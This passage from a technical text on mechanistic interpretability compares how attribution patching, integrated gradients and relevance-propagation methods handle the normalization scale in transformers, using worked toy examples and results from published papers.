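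Patches of the whole residual stream are another matter. Nanda expected them to work almost perfectly near the final layer, where little but a linear map to the logits remains, and was surprised to find that they did not. The final normalization alone explains part of this. Suppose that a patch replaces the stream there with one that is $r$ times as long and at an angle $\theta$ to the original. Let $m_0$ and $m'$ be the metric before and after, leaving out the bias term. The real change and the two estimates are then

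$$\Delta = m' - m_0, \qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{full}} = r\,(m' - m_0\cos\theta), \qquad \hat\Delta_{\text{frozen}} = r\,m' - m_0.$$

If the two streams have equal length, the frozen-scale estimate is exact and the full-derivative estimate is off by $(1-\cos\theta)\,m_0$, by the gap formula. For example, if $\cos\theta = 0.8$ and the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" goes from −3 to 3, the real change is 6 but the full derivative gives 5.4. If a metric equals 15 on both prompts, with the same angle, the real change is zero but the full derivative gives 3. For a zero ablation of the whole stream, $r = 0$ and the full derivative gives no change.

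Nanda writes that LayerNorm "completely breaks things" when the whole residual stream is patched. In the "Mary" and "John" example, the final normalization alone does not justify that claim. If the two streams have equal length, the estimate is more than half the real change as long as the angle between them is less than 90 degrees. The errors he saw probably also came from differences in length and from the blocks after the patch, since he patched the stream at the start of each layer.

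On GPT-2 small, he found that the estimates were poor for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer, but good for other layer outputs and for heads. These results fit his argument but do not isolate the effect of normalization. He suspects that the first MLP layer acts as an extension of the token embedding, which has a discrete structure that a linear estimate handles badly. Patching the whole stream also changes many features at once, and a first-order estimate misses their interactions.

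### How patch size affects the two estimates

The earlier example with $c_1 = (3, 0)$ and $c_2 = (0, 4)$ shows how the comparison changes with the size of a patch. The layer normalizes the sum $c_1 + c_2$ to unit length, and the output is the first entry of the normalized vector, initially 0.6. The table gives the change in output when we remove a tenth, half or all of one component.

| Removed | Real change | Full derivative | Frozen scale |
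|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $c_1$ | −0.0405 | −0.0384 | −0.0600 |
| 50% of $c_1$ | −0.249 | −0.192 | −0.300 |
| 100% of $c_1$ | −0.600 | −0.384 | −0.600 |
| 10% of $c_2$ | +0.0402 | +0.0384 | 0 |
| 50% of $c_2$ | +0.232 | +0.192 | 0 |
| 100% of $c_2$ | +0.400 | +0.384 | 0 |

Shrinking $c_1$ from 3 to 2.7 lowers the output by 0.0405. The full derivative gives an estimate of this drop that is about 5% too low, while freezing the scale gives one that is almost 50% too high because it ignores the decrease in the denominator. When we remove $c_1$ completely, only the frozen-scale estimate is exact. The two estimates have equal error when we remove a little under half of $c_1$.

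The full derivative is more accurate for $c_2$ at every removal size, because $c_2$ affects the output only through the scale. The estimate's error is 17% when we remove half of $c_2$ and 4% when we remove all of it. The smaller error is partly luck, because the output first rises faster than its initial slope and then levels off.

In this example, each component makes up a large part of the stream. But in a large model, completely removing one head may change the stream by only a few percent, which is still a small patch at the normalization layers.

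Kramár and colleagues analyse a similar toy model that only divides a vector by its length. They measure error as the distance between the predicted and actual normalized vectors, which includes every output entry, while the table above covers only one. If the original vector has length 1, the frozen-scale error is $|r-1|$, the change in length. They find that freezing the scale mostly hurts when the patched vector is close to the original. Freezing it helps when the two vectors have the same length, or when their cosine similarity is below one half, except in unusual cases where the patch lengthens the vector along its original direction.

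Their two error formulas can be combined into one exact condition. The frozen scale has the smaller error when

$$2\cos\theta - 1 < r\cos\theta < 1.$$

The middle quantity, $r\cos\theta$, is the patched vector's component along the original direction, as a fraction of the original length. For a small patch, $\cos\theta$ is close to 1 and the allowed range is very narrow. Removing 10% of $c_1$ gives $r\cos\theta = 0.964$, below the lower limit of 0.998, so the full derivative is more accurate. A replacement with the same length as the original always satisfies the condition, but if the patch is small, both errors are tiny.

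The condition does not determine which method is more accurate for a particular metric. Removing all of $c_2$ gives $r\cos\theta = 0.36$ and a lower limit of 0.2, so the frozen scale predicts the whole normalized vector better, with an error of 0.40 against 0.51. But the full derivative predicts the change in the first entry almost correctly, while the frozen scale captures none of it.

### A second-order correction

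An analyst who keeps the full derivative can reduce its error by adding the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\Delta \approx \delta\cdot\nabla m + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation, and the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the metric with respect to that activation. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) splits the error of attribution patching into this quadratic term and a smaller cubic remainder, assuming that the Hessian changes smoothly along the path of the patch. The correction for one patch needs only one product $H\delta$, which software can calculate without constructing $H$.

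When $c_1$ is completely removed in the example, the correction changes the predicted fall in output from 0.384 to 0.591, close to the actual fall of 0.6. For $c_2$, it makes the estimate worse, changing the predicted rise from 0.384 to 0.561 when the actual rise is 0.4.

The difference comes from the interaction between the numerator and denominator of the output. For $c_1$, the quadratic term includes this interaction, which exactly cancels the 0.216 that the first-order estimate wrongly restored. $c_2$ adds nothing to the numerator, so it has no such interaction. Its quadratic term reflects only the curvature of one divided by the length, and the actual curve flattens long before $c_2$ is fully removed. Adding the third-order term moves the prediction to 0.585, even further from the true value.

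For smaller patches, the correction improves the estimates for both components. When we remove half of $c_1$, the corrected estimate is a fall of 0.244, and the actual fall is 0.249. When we remove half of $c_2$, the corrected estimate is a rise of 0.236, and the actual rise is 0.232. The cubic remainder must be small for the method to work, and it is small in these cases, but not when a patch removes most of the stream.

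The quadratic correction applies only to the full-derivative estimate, because the frozen-scale estimate is not the first-order term of the metric's Taylor series. Adding the correction to the frozen-scale estimate for $c_1$ would change it from 0.6, which is exact, to 0.807. The correction also takes more compute than attribution patching, since each component has its own $\delta$ and needs its own product with the Hessian, so it is more practical for checking a shortlist than for scoring every component.

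### Edge attribution patching and AtP*

Standard tools built on attribution patching also keep the derivative of the scale by default. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) extend the method from components to edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the earlier component's output by the gradient at the later component's input. Syed and colleagues compute all the gradients in one ordinary PyTorch backward pass, so each normalization contributes its full derivative.

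Normalization affects edges more directly than components. For example, the gradient at one head's query input flows back only through that head's query and the normalization before it. No skip path bypasses the normalization, so this gradient is exactly orthogonal to the residual stream at that point. The scores for zero-ablating the edges into that input therefore sum to zero, however much the head depends on its query.

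AtP\*, the improved version of attribution patching from Kramár's group, makes two repairs that leave the gradient's path through normalization layers unchanged. One repair addresses saturated attention. When a head gives almost all its attention to one token, the softmax is nearly flat and its gradient is close to zero, even though a different query or key could redirect the attention completely. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights with the patched query or key, then multiplies the actual change in those weights by the gradient with respect to them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes. The gradient with respect to the attention weights still comes from the ordinary backward pass through every later normalization.

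The other fix, GradDrop, addresses cancellation. A component may have a large direct effect on the output and an almost equally large opposite effect through later layers, so a small error in estimating either one can make the total estimate far too small. Two of the neurons that ordinary attribution patching missed had direct effects about 5 and 12 times their total effects. GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores with a small rescaling. Dropping a layer also removes the paths through its normalizations, but those normalizations keep their full derivative in all the other passes.

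GradDrop never drops the final normalization, so it cannot correct a cancellation that happens there. A component that makes up most of the residual stream and most of the logit can therefore still have a direct score near zero. Kramár and colleagues think freezing the scale would likely improve estimates for patches of the whole residual stream, but they leave the experiment to future work. They expect freezing to be generally unhelpful for the heads and neurons they study, whose patches are small compared with the stream.

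For edges, freezing the scale also saves computation. The Jacobian between two neurons, apart from their activation functions, is then the product of their weights divided by a stored number. Software can multiply the weights once and reuse the result at every token, which reduces the main computation per token by a factor of $d$, the width of the residual stream. The full derivative does not allow this shortcut in the same form, because normalization removes a different direction for each token.

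## Integrated gradients across a normalization layer

Attribution patching uses the slope of the metric at a single point, but the slope through a normalization layer can change a lot over the course of a patch. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the slope along the path from a baseline to the actual activation. With enough steps, this removes the error caused by curvature. The scores still depend on which activations vary along the path, and they are unreliable when the path starts at zero.

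### Definition and completeness

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced IG to explain a network's prediction in terms of its input features, such as pixels or word embeddings. Let $x$ be the input, $x'$ a baseline that represents the absence of the input, and $m$ the metric. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt.$$

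The same formula works inside the network if a component's activation vector takes the place of $x_i$ and a dot product takes the place of the multiplication. Completeness follows from the chain rule, because the integrands add up to the derivative of $m$ along the path:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = \int_0^1 \frac{d}{dt}\,m\big(x' + t(x-x')\big)\,dt = m(x) - m(x').$$

Software replaces the integral with an average over a finite number of points. Sundararajan and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

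Sundararajan and colleagues designed integrated gradients (IG) to fix a failure of ordinary gradients. Their example is the function $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the gradient method gives $x$ a score of 0, while IG with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1. They require attribution methods to satisfy sensitivity, which means that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. A normalization layer also has a flat direction, because scaling up the residual stream vector does not change the layer's output.

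### Why IG needs the full derivative

The proof of completeness requires the integrand to be the true derivative of the metric. With a frozen scale it is not, and the two-component example shows the effect. In that example, $c_1 = (3,0)$, $c_2 = (0,4)$, and the output is the first entry of their sum after normalization to unit length. Writing the sum as $(u,v)$, the output is $u/\sqrt{u^2+v^2}$.

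To score $c_1$ by IG, we raise $u$ from 0 to 3 and keep $v$ at 4. With the frozen scale, the slope at each point is $1/\sqrt{u^2+16}$, and its integral is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. The real effect of $c_1$ is 0.6, which we got exactly from the frozen-scale slope at the endpoint alone, so averaging over the path makes the estimate worse. For $c_2$, the frozen-scale slope is zero at every point, so the score is also zero, but the real effect is −0.4. This violates sensitivity, and adding more integration steps does not fix it.

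The frozen-scale slopes are not the gradient of any function. If they were, the derivative of the first slope with respect to $v$ would equal the derivative of the second with respect to $u$, but those derivatives are $-v/(u^2+v^2)^{3/2}$ and zero. The total score between two fixed endpoints therefore depends on the path between them, so it cannot in general equal the change in output.

An analyst could instead store $\sigma$ from the original input and reuse it in the forward pass at every step. This makes the layer linear and the scores complete again, but they add up to the change in output of the modified model, not the original one.

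Freezing the scale also conflicts with implementation invariance, another requirement in the same paper, which says that two networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Ordinary gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function, whereas frozen-scale gradients also depend on the formula used to compute it. For positive $u$, our output also equals $1/\sqrt{1+(v/u)^2}$, and if we treat the square root here as a constant, both scores become zero. The requirement matters less for components than for inputs, though, because anyone who scores attention heads is already asking about one particular implementation.

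### Moving one component at a time

The simplest way to apply IG inside a network is to move one component's activation from its replacement value to its actual value, letting the other components' contributions to the stream change only where the moving component affects them downstream. Completeness requires the scores to sum to the change in output, and here there is only one score, so it must equal the whole change. *When Attribution Patching Lies* points out that activation patching measures exactly this quantity.

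In the example, the integrals are 0.6 for $c_1$ and −0.4 for $c_2$. A few steps are enough to get close:

| Component | Endpoint gradient | One midpoint step | Two midpoint steps | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c_1$ | 0.384 | 0.616 | 0.604 | 0.600 |
| $c_2$ | −0.384 | −0.512 | −0.425 | −0.400 |

A midpoint step evaluates the gradient halfway along its part of the path. For $c_2$, a single step is less accurate than using the endpoint gradient alone, because the endpoint gradient happened to be nearly right and the slope is steeper in the middle. With two steps, the error falls to about a quarter of its one-step value, which is the usual rate for the midpoint rule on a smooth function.

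The effect of removing a component is harder to estimate when that component makes up most of the stream. In the earlier example with $a = (1,0)$ and $b = (0,7)$, removing $b$ raises the first output entry by 1.21. The endpoint gradient predicts 0.20 and one midpoint step predicts 0.72. The output changes fastest when $b$ is almost gone, at the opposite end of the path from where the endpoint gradient is taken.

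This version of IG takes a lot of compute because each component needs its own path, and each step on that path needs a forward and a backward pass. *When Attribution Patching Lies* calculates that for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads, ten steps per head would take 10,240 backward passes per prompt and about 25 GPU-days for a whole task. Activation patching would give the exact answer with only 1,024 forward passes per prompt, so IG on separate paths is a poor shortcut for whole heads. It is more useful for dividing up an effect within a component. For example, moving a whole MLP layer along one path gives every neuron in the layer a score, and the scores add up to the effect of patching the layer.

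### Moving all components together

Moving every component at once takes less compute, because all the scores come from the same set of gradients and the number of passes depends only on the number of steps. But the gradient for each component then comes from points where the others have moved too, so its score includes part of its interactions with them.

A second-order expansion shows how much. Let $\delta_i$ be the change in component $i$, $g_i$ the gradient with respect to it at the starting point, and $H_{ij}$ the block of second derivatives between components $i$ and $j$. Ignoring higher orders, the two scores are

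$$\text{alone: } \delta_i\cdot g_i + \tfrac12\,\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\,\delta_i, \qquad \text{together: } \delta_i\cdot g_i + \tfrac12\sum_j \delta_i^\top H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

The joint path splits each pairwise interaction evenly between the two components involved. Normalization makes these interactions unavoidable because all components at a position share one $\sigma$.

Suppose that a counterfactual prompt replaces $c_1$ with $(4,0)$ and $c_2$ with $(0,3)$, which raises the output from 0.6 to 0.8. Patching either component alone raises the output to 0.707, so each has an effect of −0.107, and the two effects add up to −0.214. IG along the joint path gives scores of −0.101 and −0.099, which add up to the actual difference of −0.2, but neither score equals the effect of patching its component alone.

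Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, is a joint method. Unlike ordinary edge attribution patching, it averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual and the original prompt, and at an intermediate point all the activations have changed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* therefore treats EAP-IG as measuring something different from per-head IG. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, list it among the methods that estimate the effect of perturbing each edge individually, which describes how people use the scores.

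EAP-IG requires little compute. With $S$ steps, it takes $S$ forward and backward passes per prompt, regardless of how many edges the model has. On GPT-2, scoring 32,491 edges over 100 examples took 4.9 seconds on one GPU, about three times as long as edge attribution patching without integration.

One version of EAP-IG interpolates only the token embeddings and recomputes everything after them. The internal activations then follow curved paths, but the score still multiplies their total change by an average gradient. Completeness therefore holds for the embeddings but generally not for the edges.

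*Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, uses an IG variant that falls between the two kinds of path. It scores learned features by moving the features of one layer output together while later layers respond as usual. Features in the same layer therefore share their interactions, including those through $\sigma$, but features in different layers get separate paths. The compute grows with the number of steps times the number of layer outputs, which is more than EAP-IG needs but far less than one path per feature would need.

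### The zero baseline

For text models, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an embedding of zeros as a baseline. Normalization makes this a poor choice. The direction of the input never changes along the line from 0 to $x$, so the layer's output is nearly constant except very close to zero, where $\varepsilon$ is no longer negligible compared with the input's variance.

This calculation applies the IG formula to the two-component example and is not from a published experiment. It adds $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$ to the squared length, so that the output is $u/\sqrt{u^2+v^2+\varepsilon}$, and scales both components from 0 to their full size. The output reaches 99% of its final value within the first 0.5% of the path and then stays near 0.6. The IG scores are about 3.31 for $c_1$ and −2.71 for $c_2$. They add up to 0.6, as completeness requires, but both are larger than 2.7 in magnitude, even though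 no entry of a unit vector can exceed 1 and removing either component changes the output by at most 0.6.

These large scores come from the way the gradient grows near zero. Halving the input of a normalization layer doubles its gradient, so at a fraction $t$ of the path each component's score is $1/t$ times its score at the end. The integral of $1/t$ grows logarithmically as its lower limit approaches zero, and $\varepsilon$ sets that limit. For a small $\varepsilon$, the result is

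$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \text{score}_i^{\text{full}}\,\ln\frac{2\lVert x\rVert}{\sqrt\varepsilon} + p_i\,m_0,$$

where $p_i$ is the component's share of the stream's length and $m_0$ is the output. The logarithm is about 8.06 here. IG from a zero baseline therefore returns the full-derivative score multiplied by eight, plus a share of the output. Since the full-derivative scores add up to zero, completeness comes entirely from the second term. Reducing $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-12}$ would change the scores to 6.41 and −5.81, although it would have no noticeable effect on the output at $x$.

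Freezing the scale does no better. On the same path, it gives scores of about 4.84 for $c_1$ and 0 for $c_2$, which add up to far more than the total of 0.6.

In practice, a finite number of steps tends to miss the region near zero, and completeness fails too. The table gives the full-derivative scores for evenly spaced midpoint steps.

| Steps | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.64 | −1.64 | 0.00 |
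| 50 | 2.26 | −2.25 | 0.01 |
| 300 | 2.95 | −2.80 | 0.15 |
| Exact integral | 3.31 | −2.71 | 0.60 |

With ten steps, the scores cancel just as they do for a single gradient at the endpoint. With 300 steps, they still sum to only a quarter of the output. Mehri and colleagues prove that, for LayerNorm without gain or bias and any fixed number of steps, the sum of the scores tends to zero as $\varepsilon$ does. The individual scores can still be large, as they are here.

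Mehri and colleagues also measured how far IG falls short of completeness in seven vision transformers, using 50 steps, a zero baseline and 100 images. The average gap was 6.2 logits, compared with 8.3 for the input times a single gradient. On one model, CLIP-H, integration increased the gap from 1.3 to 8.2. They attribute IG's gap to numerical instability, which they argue is unavoidable given their LayerNorm proof. The measurements are consistent with that explanation but do not rule out others, because sharp changes in attention along the path could also contribute.

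In a full transformer, the severity of the problem depends on what the path scales. If it scales only the token embeddings, the first attention block reaches nearly its full output almost immediately. After that, the residual stream is the sum of a small but growing embedding and block outputs of ordinary size, so its direction changes gradually and later normalizations behave smoothly. Coarse steps still miss the initial jump, but they capture the rest. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, so zeroing only the token embeddings avoids even that jump. If the path scales every component output at once, the skip connections do not help, because the final normalization receives exactly $tx$. The calculation above then applies in full to the components' direct effects.

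Completeness alone doesn't determine which scores to trust, because every path from the baseline to the input satisfies it. Adding $c_1$ before $c_2$ gives them scores of 1 and −0.4, respectively, while the opposite order gives them 0.6 and 0. Both pairs add up to 0.6, as do 3.31 and −2.71. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the simplest path and treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) notes that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and it uses additional axioms to single out IG. None of these axioms requires a score to match the effect of removing a component.

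A counterfactual baseline avoids the singularity because both ends of the path are ordinary residual streams. On the path from $(4,3)$ to $(3,4)$ in the earlier example, the stream's length never falls below 4.95, and a single midpoint step gives each component a score of −0.101, within 2% of the exact scores. Even when two streams of equal length are at right angles, the midpoint has 71% of their length. The path comes close to zero only when the streams point in nearly opposite directions.

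## Methods that treat the scale as a constant

Several attribution methods drop the derivative of $\sigma$ from the backward pass. The code change is nearly the same in each, but some researchers make it so that the scores sum to the output, and others make it to measure what a component contributes before normalization rescales everything else.

### The change in code

A LayerNorm with a frozen scale stores $\sigma$ in the forward pass and divides the incoming gradient by it in the backward pass. For one token position:

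```
forward(x):   xc = x - mean(x);  sigma = sqrt(mean(xc**2) + eps)
              save sigma
              return gamma * xc / sigma + beta
backward(g):  h = gamma * g / sigma
              return h - mean(h)
```

The last line subtracts a mean because the forward pass also subtracts one, and this method still differentiates that step. RMSNorm doesn't subtract a mean, so its backward pass just returns `h`. An ordinary LayerNorm would also store `z = xc / sigma` and return `h - mean(h) - z * mean(z * h)`, where the last term comes from differentiating `sigma`.

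In PyTorch, calling `detach()` on `sigma` in the forward code stops gradients from flowing through it, so the backward pass doesn't have to be written by hand. Ali and colleagues note that the resulting method runs at least as fast as ordinary gradient times input, and usually faster, because the software has less to differentiate.

A simple test shows whether code freezes the scale or computes the full derivative. With $\beta$ set to zero, the test compares the sum of the layer's input times the returned gradient with the sum of its output times the incoming gradient. The two sums match if the scale is frozen, but the first is close to zero if the code uses the full derivative.

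### Relevance propagation and the LN-rule

The practice comes from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues devised in 2015 for image classifiers. LRP takes the value of one output, calls it relevance, and passes it backwards through the network until every input has a share. The total should stay the same at each layer, a property called conservation. In a linear layer $y_j = \sum_i x_i w_{ij}$, each output divides its relevance among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

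$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'} w_{i'j}}\,R(y_j).$$

Gradient times input fits into the same scheme. Let $J_{ji}$ be the derivative of $y_j$ with respect to $x_i$. If $R(y_j)$ is $y_j$ times the gradient at $y_j$, then $R(y_j)/y_j$ is that gradient, and the chain rule gives

$$R(x_i) = x_i \sum_j J_{ji}\,\frac{R(y_j)}{y_j}.$$

Ali and colleagues used this form to check each layer of a transformer for conservation, and found that attention heads and LayerNorm break it. An attention head changes the total relevance by an amount that depends on the covariance between the attention scores and the token vectors it averages. LayerNorm loses nearly all the relevance, which is the zero total derived earlier.

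Their repair for LayerNorm, the LN-rule, treats $1/\sigma$ as a constant. The layer is then linear, with weights $(\delta_{ij} - 1/d)/\sigma$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. Substituting these weights into the rule for linear layers gives

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,(\delta_{ij} - 1/d)}{x_j - \mu}\,R(y_j).$$

The scale has cancelled. (Ali and colleagues describe the number in place of $d$ as the number of tokens, but LayerNorm averages over the $d$ entries of one token's vector.) To recover the frozen gradient, let $g_j$ be the gradient at $y_j$, so that $R(y_j) = y_j g_j = (x_j - \mu)\,g_j/\sigma$. The factor $x_j - \mu$ cancels as well, leaving

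$$R(x_i) = x_i\cdot\frac{1}{\sigma}\sum_j (\delta_{ij} - 1/d)\,g_j.$$

This is the input times the result of the `backward` function above, with a gain of 1. So the LN-rule and detaching the scale are the same method.

For attention, Ali and colleagues propose the AH-rule, which treats the attention weights as constants and therefore sends no relevance to the queries. They tested conservation on two trained models, one for the sentiment of film reviews and one for handwritten digits. With both rules, the scores of the input embeddings summed to roughly the output, with small gaps that they attribute to biases. Ordinary gradient times input did much worse, and on the digits its totals were almost anticorrelated with the output.

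A pre-norm model can easily produce the result that surprised Ali and colleagues. Under the full derivative, the embeddings' total score is the negative of the total for all later blocks, so if the blocks' scores rise with the output, the embeddings' scores fall.

### Relevance rules as modified gradients

In *AttnLRP*, Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) extended LRP to the parts of attention that the AH-rule leaves out. They kept the constant scale for normalization, but regarded it as a heuristic and set out to derive it from a Taylor expansion.

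Mean subtraction is linear and needs no special treatment, so the remaining step is $f_j(x) = x_j/\sigma(x)$. Expanding it around a reference point $\tilde x$ gives

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}(\tilde x)\,x_i + \tilde b_j.$$

Each input receives relevance according to its term in the sum. The remainder $\tilde b_j$ contains everything else, including the approximation error, and any relevance assigned to it does not reach the inputs. If $\tilde x$ is the actual input, $J$ is the full derivative, so the sum is close to zero and the remainder receives almost all the relevance.

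Achtibat and colleagues choose $\tilde x = 0$ instead. The product rule multiplies the derivative of $1/\sigma$ by $\tilde x_j$, which is zero, so only $J_{ji} = \delta_{ij}/\sqrt\varepsilon$ is left. Each input entry therefore affects only the output entry with the same index. If the remainder is left out or spread evenly, each input entry receives all the relevance of its matching output entry, so $R(x_i) = R(y_i)$.

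The large remainder weakens this derivation. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a variance of 1, the linear term is about $1{,}000\,x_j$, whereas the layer's output is about $x_j$. The expansion determines which entry should receive the relevance, but the amount comes from requiring that no relevance be lost. The derivation gives no reason to think that a constant scale approximates the layer well at ordinary inputs.

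The rule can be written as a modified gradient. Since $R(y_i) = y_i g_i$ and $y_i = x_i/\sigma$, where $g_i$ is the incoming gradient and $\sigma$ is the stored scale, the rule gives $R(x_i) = x_i\cdot(g_i/\sigma)$. More generally, if relevance passes unchanged through a function that acts on each entry separately, the modified derivative is the function's output divided by its input. LXT's *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*, from the documentation of the AttnLRP software, derives this for SiLU, an activation function common in MLPs. There, $\mathrm{SiLU}(x)/x$ replaces the ordinary slope at $x$, just as $1/\sigma$ replaces the full Jacobian in normalization.

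Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, proved that all of AttnLRP can be computed this way. The original software replaced every layer's backward function, while the new version changes only those of the nonlinear layers. According to LXT's *Quickstart*, the two differ only in efficiency. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the gradient form to rank the inputs of a trained forecasting model.

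Mehri and colleagues arrived at the same treatment of LayerNorm by asking why gradient attribution had worked on convolutional networks. Near any input, such a network is a linear map plus biases, so input times gradient, plus the corresponding terms for the biases, adds up exactly to the output. This still holds with batch normalization after training.

Transformers lose the property wherever they multiply or divide two quantities that both depend on the input. The attributions for a product sum to twice its value, because the product rule assigns the full value to each factor. LibraGrad, Mehri and colleagues' method for vision transformers, halves the gradient through each factor if both factors have the property. Otherwise it applies a stop-gradient to one of them. LayerNorm multiplies the centred input by $1/\sigma$, and LibraGrad applies the stop-gradient to $1/\sigma$.

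### From input scores to circuits

These methods mostly score input tokens or image patches. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, brought the rules to circuit discovery, the search for the components and connections behind a behaviour. Nanda is a co-author. Relevance patching (RelP) keeps the formula of attribution patching but replaces the gradient with the coefficient $\rho$ that LRP would multiply by the activation:

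$$\hat\Delta_{\text{RelP}} = (a' - a)\cdot\rho.$$

RelP takes the same compute as attribution patching. It uses the LN-rule for normalization, but it also changes the backward pass through attention, activation functions and gated MLPs, which multiply two branches together. Comparing RelP with attribution patching therefore tests all these rules at once, and a gain could come from any of them.

Edin and colleagues combine a frozen scale with two other changes in Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which they use inside edge attribution patching. One change recomputes the softmax at a higher temperature in the backward pass, so that the gradient does not vanish when several tokens with similar content share a head's attention. The other halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities computed from the same input, to undo the double counting that LibraGrad also corrects.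 They admit that halving is crude for a single component, because that component may affect a head's query much more than its key.

Edin and colleagues freeze the scale $\sigma$ to isolate a component's direct contribution, before any rescaling. When ablating a component enlarges the remaining contributions, they class this as a form of self-repair, because it can partly make up for the loss. In their view, the full derivative includes this compensation and so underestimates the importance of the ablated component.

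Anthropic's attribution graphs also freeze the scale. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replace a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the MLP outputs from a small number of active features. For a given prompt, they build a local replacement model that keeps the attention patterns and normalization denominators at the values recorded from the original model and adds correction terms for the transcoder's errors. On that prompt, the local replacement model's activations and logits match the original's exactly.

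With those quantities fixed, the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. An edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ then has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\;w_s^\top\,J^{\blacktriangledown}\,v_t,$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $w_s$ the vector it writes, $v_t$ the vector with which $t$ reads the stream, and $J^{\blacktriangledown}$ the Jacobian with stop-gradients on MLP outputs, attention patterns and normalization denominators. (Since $s$ can write to several layers, the full formula sums over them.) The edges into $t$ add up to its input before the activation function. Because these effects are linear, a gradient, an integrated gradient and an actual removal all give the same value for an edge within the replacement model.

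circuit-tracer's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability* describes an open-source version that computes the "direct effect" of every feature on every other. "Direct" here means that no other feature lies in between. Edin and colleagues use the word differently: their direct contribution can pass through many later components, as long as it does not act by changing $\sigma$.

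All six methods below keep $\sigma$ constant in the backward pass, but they differ in what else they change.

| Method | Source | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| LN-rule with AH-rule | Ali and colleagues | Constant weights | Ordinary gradient |
| AttnLRP | Achtibat and colleagues | Halved products, ordinary softmax gradient | Output divided by input for activations, halved products |
| LibraGrad | Mehri and colleagues | Constant weights | Constant gates in activations, halved products |
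| RelP | Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Constant weights | Constant gates in activations, halved products |
| GIM | Edin and colleagues | Halved products, softmax gradient at temperature 2 | Halved products |
| Attribution graphs | Ameisen and colleagues | Constant weights | Transcoder features |

### The conservation argument

Achtibat and colleagues value conservation because, when the scores sum to the logit, an analyst can read each one as a share of it. Arras and colleagues object that ordinary gradients explain the logit's derivatives rather than the logit itself. Scores that always sum to zero can't be used to divide up a logit of 20.

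But conservation only requires the scores to sum to the output, and many sets of scores do. In the example with $c_1 = (3,0)$ and $c_2 = (0,4)$, where the output is the first entry of the normalized sum, every rule in the following table except the last conserves the output of 0.6.

| Rule | $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Equal split | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
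| Output × share of the stream's length | 0.216 | 0.384 | 0.6 |
| Full derivative with the numerator's part doubled | 0.984 | −0.384 | 0.6 |
| Real effect of each component | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0.2 |

The full derivative assigns a total of 0.6 to the numerator and −0.6 to the denominator. The fourth rule doubles the numerator's part, which restores the sum just as well as deleting the denominator's part. That rule is nearly correct for $c_2$ but badly wrong for $c_1$, while freezing the scale is exactly correct for $c_1$ but misses $c_2$. Both satisfy conservation, so conservation is no reason to prefer either. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful decomposition must also approximate the original function as closely as possible.

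The real effects in the last row sum to 0.2 rather than to the output, so no set of scores can both conserve the output and predict the two removals correctly. An analyst who wants to predict the effects of removals has to give up conservation whenever the components interact, as they do in every normalization layer.

Conservation also depends on what the analyst multiplies by the gradient. LRP multiplies it by the activation, and RelP by the difference between two activations. At the final normalization layer, LRP relevance sums to the metric $m_0$ on the original prompt, as conservation requires. But for a patch of the whole stream, RelP scores sum to the frozen-scale estimate given earlier. Even when conservation holds on the original prompt, this estimate can be wrong if the patch changes the stream's length. For example, if the metric is 15 on both prompts and the patched stream is 20%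 longer, the scores sum to 3 even though the metric does not change.

Freezing $\sigma$ alone also does not make a whole transformer conserve relevance, because attention and the MLPs fail to conserve it too. If an analyst corrects those as well, the scores at each depth sum to the output separately, apart from biases. The embeddings' scores sum to the output, for example, and so do the scores of the residual stream halfway through the network. Adding an attention block's score to the embeddings' scores counts part of the output twice, because the block computes its result from the embeddings. Conservation therefore does not constrain how a head in layer 2 should rank against one in layer 9, which is the comparison that circuit discovery needs.

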